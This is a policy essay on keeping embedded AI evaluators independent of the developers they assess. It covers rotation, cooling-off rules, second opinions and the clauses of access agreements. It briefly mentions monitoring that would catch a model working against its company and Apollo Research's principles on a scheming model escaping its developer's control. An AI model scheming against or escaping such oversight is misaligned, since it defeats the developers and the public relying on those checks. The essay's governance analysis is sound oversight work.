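Rotation limits how long an overseer can stay with one organisation, and a cooling-off period limits where they can work next. Charnock and colleagues recommend considering both for AI evaluators, and cite nuclear power, banking and financial auditing as precedents.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They work there full time, watch operations and can enter freely. The commission's policy has been to move an inspector to another site after at most seven years. Seven years is long enough for an inspector to learn a complicated plant, but also to become friends with the people who work there.

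Nobody seems to have tested how that limit affects inspectors' judgment. The near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows that permanent presence can fail even with such a limit. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years while federal inspectors worked at the plant. The cause could have been misplaced trust in the operator, too few staff or a failure to understand the warning signs. Rotation might make the last of these worse.

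The best-known rule for bank examiners is a cooling-off period. A US law, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), covers anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. For a year after leaving, they may not take paid work from that bank or the company that controls it. Breaking the rule risks a fine of up to $250,000 and an industry ban of up to five years. Congress passed the law in 2004 after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which had hired the examiner who led the government's supervision of it.

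Research is mixed on whether people go easy on companies that might hire them. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found that credit-rating analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was strict, which fits better with banks hiring people who understand tough rules than with banks rewarding leniency. Neither study tested whether a one-year ban on such moves makes examiners more candid.

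Financial auditing has both kinds of rule. In American public companies, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years and stay off that company's audit for another five, though the audit firm can remain. Under a one-year cooling-off rule, if a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief, the firm can't audit that company for the following year, which gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go next.

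The best evidence for rotating audit partners comes from China. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work, and the successor may have caught problems the departing partner no longer noticed. Replacing the whole audit firm looks riskier. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a company, with no increase after a long relationship. Companies planning fraud may be more likely to change auditors, so new auditors' inexperience may not fully explain this result.

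### What rotation would cost an AI evaluator

A seven-year limit would be pointless for AI evaluators, because the systems they learned in their first year would be gone long before the limit applied. The pilots at OpenAI are short enough not to need a limit. Whether to set one matters most for METR's team at Anthropic, whose work there has no planned end date.

Suppose a new evaluator takes two months to learn a developer's systems. If the whole team changes every six months, it spends a third of its time learning. If it changes once a year, that falls to a sixth, but for two months of every year nobody on the team knows the systems well. A team of six could instead replace one person every two months. Each would still stay a year and spend a sixth of it learning, but five experienced people would always be there. Those five could pass their leniency on to the newcomer, who should therefore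 record an independent judgment of some open problems before hearing what the others think.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that rotation reduces continuity and requires enough evaluators. Rotating individuals is more realistic than rotating organisations while so few organisations are qualified. It would also have an effect similar to the one found in China, because evaluators would know that a colleague would soon read their files.

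Charnock and colleagues suggest that a cooling-off period could cover both the developer assessed and its competitors. The banking law covers only the bank examined, so an examiner can join a rival the next day. An AI evaluator barred from every frontier developer for a year would be excluded from most of the best-paid jobs in the field, and some strong candidates would never apply. Because systems change every month, the evaluator's knowledge would also be out of date after a year, although that would help a developer worried about secrets reaching its competitors.

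A narrower rule might achieve most of the benefit. It could bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year after assessing it, and require them to report any developer that approaches them about a job and immediately stop working on its evaluation. The common fund could pay part of their salary during that year. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, and put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

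### Second opinions

Rotation brings in a fresh observer only occasionally. Another approach is to have more than one observer look at the same thing.

American bank supervision provides good evidence that rotating examiners can expose leniency. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule was fixed, the banks' condition is unlikely to explain the difference. Banks also failed more often where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Nobody could have measured this difference in leniency if each bank had always had the same examiner.

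It may help if the observers answer to different people. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. For AI, a developer-funded evaluator and one funded by a government or charity could answer the same question separately, then publish both answers. Two teams would cost more and take up more of the developer's time, so this is best kept for the most important questions, such as whether a monitoring system would catch a model working against the company.

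Where there is no second organisation, the evaluator's colleagues outside the developer can review the findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest this as a substitute for rotation and a protection during long stays. A study of credit ratings by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, also described by Duflo and colleagues, supports the idea. Within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that had issued the ratings.

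Reviewers in the home office can't do much if the access terms keep them from seeing the evidence. They may notice that a conclusion is softer than the reasons given for it, but not that the evaluator has ignored the worst log. The developer could let a colleague of the evaluator who hasn't worked alongside its staff visit for a few days to read the evidence. Review can also soften a report, as David Beim found when layers of vetting weakened examiners' findings at the New York Fed. A record of each reviewer's changes would show whether review was making the findings sharper or softer.

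### How newsrooms divided the work

News organisations routinely combined several of these safeguards. In 2003, they chose which reporters to embed, paid them and decided their next jobs. Newspapers also tend to move foreign correspondents every few years, partly so that a newcomer will notice what the previous correspondent had come to take for granted.

Editors who had never met the platoon decided how to use an embedded reporter's account. Large newspapers and news agencies often had a writer away from the front combine reports from several units, from Baghdad and from official briefings into one main story. When the Pentagon and William Branigin gave different accounts of the shooting of Iraqi civilians in a car, editors at the *Washington Post* could compare them. An embedded reporter who had grown too fond of the soldiers would have had less influence on the main story than on their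 own dispatch.

This worked less well when the editors had only one side's account. On 3 April 2003, the *Post* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Private Jessica Lynch had shot several Iraqi soldiers before her capture. In June the paper reported that her gun had jammed and that she had killed nobody. No reporter had been with her convoy, so the editors had no independent account to compare with the officials' story.

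AI evaluators have started to make some of these comparisons. Charnock and colleagues describe a detailed questionnaire that METR sent to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It covered their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. Someone reading all four sets of answers could see whether one company's practice was unusual, but METR still relied on the companies for much of the information.

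Newspapers could employ editors and reporters in Baghdad as well as embedded reporters because readers and advertisers paid for them all. The Pentagon could not cut off that money by ending an embed. Evaluators have few sources of income apart from developers, governments and donors. A common fund would come closest to a newspaper's position if it paid for people both inside and outside the companies, and for someone to compare their findings.

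## An access agreement, clause by clause

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it signs, while the developer still wants credit for letting it in. Fair terms are also easier to agree on before anyone knows what the evaluation will find, because a developer could find it much harder to promise not to delete bad news once it has seen a damaging draft. Charnock and colleagues note that security testers already settle such terms in advance, in engagement letters and rules of engagement with the companies whose systems they test.

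Clear terms mainly help with self-censorship and readers' trust. They do little about capture, which needs other remedies, such as rotation and second opinions.

### Four proposals compared

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 lists five minimum conditions. Developers should use independent evaluators, embed several organisations with different expertise, let them be open about their methods and findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them as much access as highly privileged employees have.

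The Forum's older standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, before any embedded assessment had happened. Transluce describes it on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. The letter mainly lists what developers should offer, while evaluators use the AEF-1 checklist to show how independent an evaluation was. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, so both documents partly reflect what evaluators want for themselves.

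Apollo Research's narrower principles cover the risk that a scheming model escapes its developer's control. Under them, each assessment centers on safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and says many come from independent auditing in other industries. The recommendations of Charnock and colleagues come closest to a draft contract.

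All of these proposals favour outside scrutiny that the public can read about. The letter and the recommendations also agree on editorial control, limited redactions and pay that doesn't depend on the findings. They differ more on what happens after an evaluator finds something serious.

| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum letter | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access to match | Senior staff doing comparable risk assessments | The same, or senior alignment researchers |
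| Refusing a request | Exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data | Only for a specific reason, which the evaluator hears |
| Public reports | Methods, findings, evidence and terms | The same in detail, at least every quarter, with a published response from the developer |
| Reaching the board | Prompt and unfiltered | For serious or unresolved concerns, after a named senior employee |
| Reaching government | Not among the five conditions | Later, if other routes have failed |

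In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

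One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required, but a less open organisation could have stopped at "No". AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which would arguably cover a job offer. But that relies on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, which people are bad at. A direct question about recent jobs and current job talks would be easy to add.

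AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It requires only disclosure of a competitor's shareholding, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire if Anthropic still holds it.

### Scope and the right to widen it

A narrow scope can prevent evaluators from investigating the most important question. METR's team at OpenAI, for example, could not examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Charnock and colleagues want the contract to specify what the evaluator may see and to include a process for requesting more access, so that the evaluator can investigate unexpected findings.

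Developers then find it harder to plan their security work, and may expose a sensitive system if they approve a request too quickly. The two sides can also disagree about whether the evaluator needs what it asked for.

A developer can get around the clause by answering requests slowly. Suppose each answer takes three weeks and each request depends on the previous answer. An evaluator with four months could make about five requests, and one with six weeks could make two. A deadline of a few working days would help, especially if the evaluator could publish a list of late answers.

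Apollo's claim-based design would let an evaluator report publicly when a dispute over scope keeps it from verifying a claim. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every AI agent in the company but show the evaluator only a third of them. The weakness is that developers will tend to make claims they expect to pass. Charnock and colleagues hope embedded evaluators will also find "unknown unknowns", which no list of claims can include. A contract could let the evaluator spend part of its time, perhaps a fifth, on questions it chooses.

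### Equal access and reasons for refusals

Under the recommended terms, the evaluator can see whatever comparable staff can see, and the developer must give a specific reason for refusing anything more. This makes it harder for the developer to steer the evaluator away from awkward records. Readers can also judge a stated reason, such as that the file named customers, much more easily than an unexplained gap.

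The main drawback for the developer is a greater risk of losing secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and persistent access. The report, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It relies on established security principles such as least privilege, giving people only the access their task requires.

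Least privilege is hard to reconcile with equal access, because an evaluator often can't say which records it needs until it has looked around. Charnock and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise: the evaluator can read widely on the company's devices but faces strict limits on taking copies away. The evaluator then depends on the company's machines for its notes, so the contract should also stop the company from reading or deleting those notes.

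A developer could evade the clause by choosing a junior employee as the comparison, or by reducing its own risk staff's access. The contract should therefore name a specific job and list the systems that its holder can use. The evaluator and that employee could occasionally run the same searches and compare the results. The developer could also cite "security" for every refusal, which would be obvious if the evaluator published how often it gave that reason.

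### Private talks with employees

Staff know things that nobody writes down, such as which alerts everyone ignores. The letter calls for "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with relevant employees. Charnock and colleagues add that these conversations let an evaluator compare the official account with staff's experience, which makes it harder for the company to withhold something important.

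Interviews take up staff time, and the company loses some control over what its employees disclose. An employee might reveal a secret unrelated to the evaluation, or a worry they have never raised with their manager. The company may be more uncomfortable with employees sharing their worries, but hearing them is much of the reason for the interviews.

A right to private talks is easy to grant and then undermine. If a manager can see from a shared calendar who met the evaluators, staff may say little or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't read. The contract is between the developer and the evaluator, so an employee may not know about it or be able to rely on it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer would have good reason to want a written promise to all staff that talking to evaluators is part of the job, with the limits stated.

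### Redactions and what readers hear about them

The letter would let a developer redact only to protect security, public safety, people's privacy, sensitive customer data, or "critical interests in intellectual property". As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, Amodei's list covers material that is commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are simply unfavourable.

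"Commercially sensitive" could be much broader than a critical interest in intellectual property, although the lists look similar. News that a company skipped a safety check might drive customers away, so it is commercially sensitive in an ordinary sense, even though the skipped check is not intellectual property.

The letter also calls for a time limit on the process, because a finding that appears a year late may be about a system that no longer exists. Lawyers working quickly for the developer are more likely to miss a real secret, and they may ask for too many redactions to compensate, so the developer should have to give a ground for each one. The contract should also specify what happens when the evaluator rejects that ground. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, which is weaker than a ruling from an independent referee but much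 easier to arrange.

The evaluator should also state whether any redactions are material. This helps keep readers from trusting a report more than they should, and it may embarrass the developer but reveals none of its secrets. The evaluator has to judge the redactions' combined effect, because twenty small cuts could each be immaterial but together remove the evidence for a conclusion.

A developer can also get something left out of a report while it is still in draft. Charnock and colleagues warn of pressure to drop a near miss from a summary because it caused no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness. If the evaluator gives in, there is no formal redaction to disclose. This is harder to do when the report is detailed, because there are fewer excuses for leaving things out.

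### Ending the agreement

The letter has no separate condition on how an agreement ends, although fear of losing access is a main cause of self-censorship. A contract could let the developer end the work early only on listed grounds, with several months' notice, and guarantee the evaluator's right to finish and publish what it has started. The developer would then have to keep hosting people it no longer trusts. It would also need the right to immediately suspend anyone who misuses access, and it could abuse that right by inventing a breach. Logs of the evaluator's activity would help settle whether a breach occurred, if both sides could read them.

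A notice period may be too short to change what an evaluator publishes. The evaluator in the earlier invented example valued two years of access at 100 points, and left out a minor criticism worth 2 points because it saw a 5% chance of losing that access if it published. If the value is spread evenly over the two years, six months' guaranteed access leaves 75 points at risk. The expected loss from publishing is then 3.75 points, which is more than the criticism is worth, so the evaluator would still leave it out. It would need about 15 months' guaranteed access before it published.

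The developer can also wait for the contract to run out. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address developers using future access to influence current evaluations. That would be hard for any voluntary agreement, because a promise to renew regardless of what the evaluator finds is just a longer contract.

### Retaliation and lawsuits

An evaluator with a small budget might soften a conclusion because it can't afford to defend a lawsuit, even one it would win. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract include a safe harbour (a promise not to sue) for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The letter also covers choosing reasonable methods and reaching unflattering conclusions, and it includes a request that funding continue after a harsh report.

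The developer gives up a legal remedy it might need, for example if a careless test disrupted a live system, so Charnock and colleagues would make the safe harbour depend on the evaluator using agreed methods and staying within scope. But the most valuable findings are often ones that few people expected, and an evaluator is most likely to go out of scope when following a lead towards them. Any approval to widen the scope should therefore extend the safe harbour too.

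Outsiders can also sue or demand documents. Courts may find it easier to obtain board minutes and incident reports once the developer has shared them with an evaluator, which gives company lawyers a reason to resist sharing. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator warn the developer of any demand for documents where the law allows, and that both seek confidential treatment for sensitive material.

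No safe harbour covers subtler forms of retaliation. A developer can answer the evaluator's messages more slowly, assign its least helpful engineer as a contact, or publicly praise a competing evaluator. A clause against any of these would be very difficult to write.

### Escalation to the board and then to government

A company can leave a serious weakness unfixed even after an evaluator reports it accurately. In METR's first pilot, Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

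Charnock and colleagues recommend that every finding go first to a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The letter instead lets evaluators speak to the board promptly and directly. Reporting to the senior employee first lets managers fix ordinary problems without involving the board. Direct access is better if the senior employee approved what went wrong.

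Executives lose some control over what directors hear, and directors who have received a warning can't later say they didn't know. Managers might therefore try to keep a matter "under review" so that it never counts as unresolved. A deadline would prevent this, for example by automatically sending the board any serious finding still open after 30 days. The board may still do nothing if it lacks independent members or the will to overrule management.

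For serious cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent danger, Charnock and colleagues describe a tailored and largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would name the body and set the threshold for reporting. This is the riskiest clause for a developer, since it could lead to an investigation, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may be difficult to get while embedding is voluntary. They also want individual evaluators to be free to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities without punishment by the developer or their own employer. Protection from the employer matters if the evaluator's managers want to preserve the relationship with the developer.

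### One skipped check under two contracts

In an invented example, a developer's rules require staff to test the monitoring system before they let a new internal model run code unattended. An engineer tells an evaluator in an interview that her team skipped the test in March to meet a deadline. The model ran for 11 days before anyone tested the monitoring system, which passed.

Under the first contract, the developer may redact any non-public information. It may also refuse requests for records without giving a reason. The evaluator can publish what staff say only if the developer confirms it or the evaluator proves it independently. But the evaluator controls its own conclusions and may say that material is missing.

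The evaluator asks for the record of permission changes, but the developer refuses to provide it or to confirm the engineer's account. Without either, the evaluator can't report that the team skipped the test. It publishes something like: "We are not confident that the company always follows its procedures for internal models. We could not report some relevant information from staff." Both sentences are true, but a reader can't tell from them whether someone filed a form late or a model ran for 11 days under untested monitoring. A company spokesman can also plausibly say that the report found no specific failure.

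The second contract follows the recommended terms. The developer has no specific reason to refuse the record, so the evaluator reads it and learns that the model got its permission on 4 March and that the test took place on 15 March. A second engineer, also speaking privately, confirms the reason. The draft goes to the executive responsible for safety, and the developer has 14 days to ask for redactions on the listed grounds. The developer removes the model's name and the technical details of the test.

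The public then reads: "In March, the company let an internal model run code unattended for 11 days before testing the monitoring system. Its rules require the test first. Two employees said the reason was a deadline. The monitoring system later passed. The company's redactions do not affect this finding." The developer responds publicly that its software will now block permission to run code unattended until someone has recorded a test. Three months later, the evaluator can check whether the software does this.

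The second contract works less well if the company kept no record and only one engineer will talk. The evaluator could report that one employee said the team had skipped the test, that the company disputed this, and that no record showed whether the test was run. That is more than the first contract allows. But if only three people worked on the team, their manager could probably guess who had spoken, and the evaluator might decide to withhold the engineer's account to protect her. The evaluator could still publish the finding that no record existed, without mentioning the interview.

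The developer could also object, on security grounds, that the gap was still unfixed. That would be a fair reason to wait a few weeks but a poor reason to remove the finding permanently.

### The exit clause

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings altogether. The public would still learn that the engagement had taken place, when, and for what purpose. The developer would receive the findings privately so it could fix any problems the evaluator had found.

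The case for an exit clause is that it might persuade reluctant developers to take part. Suppose three of ten developers have a serious hidden problem. Without the clause, five agree to host evaluators, including one of the three. With it, nine agree, including all three, but two of the three then block their reports. The public reads about one serious problem either way, but with the clause, all three companies know about their own problem, and two bare notices suggest to the public that something may be wrong.

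Readers can infer more from a notice that a report was blocked if developers rarely block reports for innocent reasons. Suppose that 20 of every 100 assessments are alarming, and that developers block 15 of those, along with 5 reassuring ones that contain too many secrets. Then 15 of the 20 blocked reports are alarming, so a reader who sees only the notice should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 75%. A developer that understood this would have less to gain from blocking a mildly critical report.

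This works only if readers know that the developer blocked the report. The clause as described requires disclosing the purpose and dates, and many people would take "independent evaluators assessed the company from March to June" as good news. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about any bare statement that a review took place. The notice would have to state that the evaluators had finished their report and the company had refused to let them publish it.

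Even with a clear notice, customers, legislators and other developers would know only that something might be wrong at the company, not what it was or whether it affected them. The clause could also affect reports that are never blocked, because an evaluator who knows the company can block the whole report might soften the draft to get most of it published.

The benefit also disappears if the developers would have taken part anyway. If all three troubled companies in the example would have accepted an evaluator without the clause, the public loses two reports by including it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently agreed to embedded work without a general right to block the findings, so offering them one now would weaken terms they have already accepted. The clause is easier to justify for a first, short assessment at a company that has never admitted anybody. METR's four-company pilot let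 companies withdraw without public notice, and an exit clause would at least improve on that.

Charnock and colleagues leave the clause out of their recommendations and want guarantees that developers can't block findings. If a hesitant developer insists on it, the contract could require that any blocked report go in full to the board and that the block expire after six months unless the developer publicly renews it.

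### What a voluntary contract can't supply

A developer that dislikes these clauses can refuse to sign. Each added protection gives it another reason to refuse, and the companies with the most to hide are probably the most reluctant. However good the contract is, an evaluator can't use it to gain access to a developer that doesn't want scrutiny.

Enforcement is also weak. An evaluator that doesn't get the access it was promised could sue, but the models it wanted to examine might be retired before the case ended, and a court would struggle to set damages for a report that couldn't be written. The public has the most to lose from a breach but normally can't sue, because it isn't a party to the contract. In practice, the main sanction is for the evaluator to say publicly that the developer broke the agreement. The right to describe the terms and how well the developer kept them may therefore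 matter more than any other clause. Apollo Research secured such a right for its OpenAI pilot, and calls it "meta-transparency".

Separate contracts also make results hard to compare. If one developer's contract allows 14 days for redactions on five grounds and another's allows 60 days on ten, the second developer's report may look better only because of those terms. The letter's signatories want conditions like theirs to be standardised, codified and enforced. Evaluators could do much of the standardising themselves by refusing to sign anything weaker than a common template, but only a legislature could make a developer sign it.
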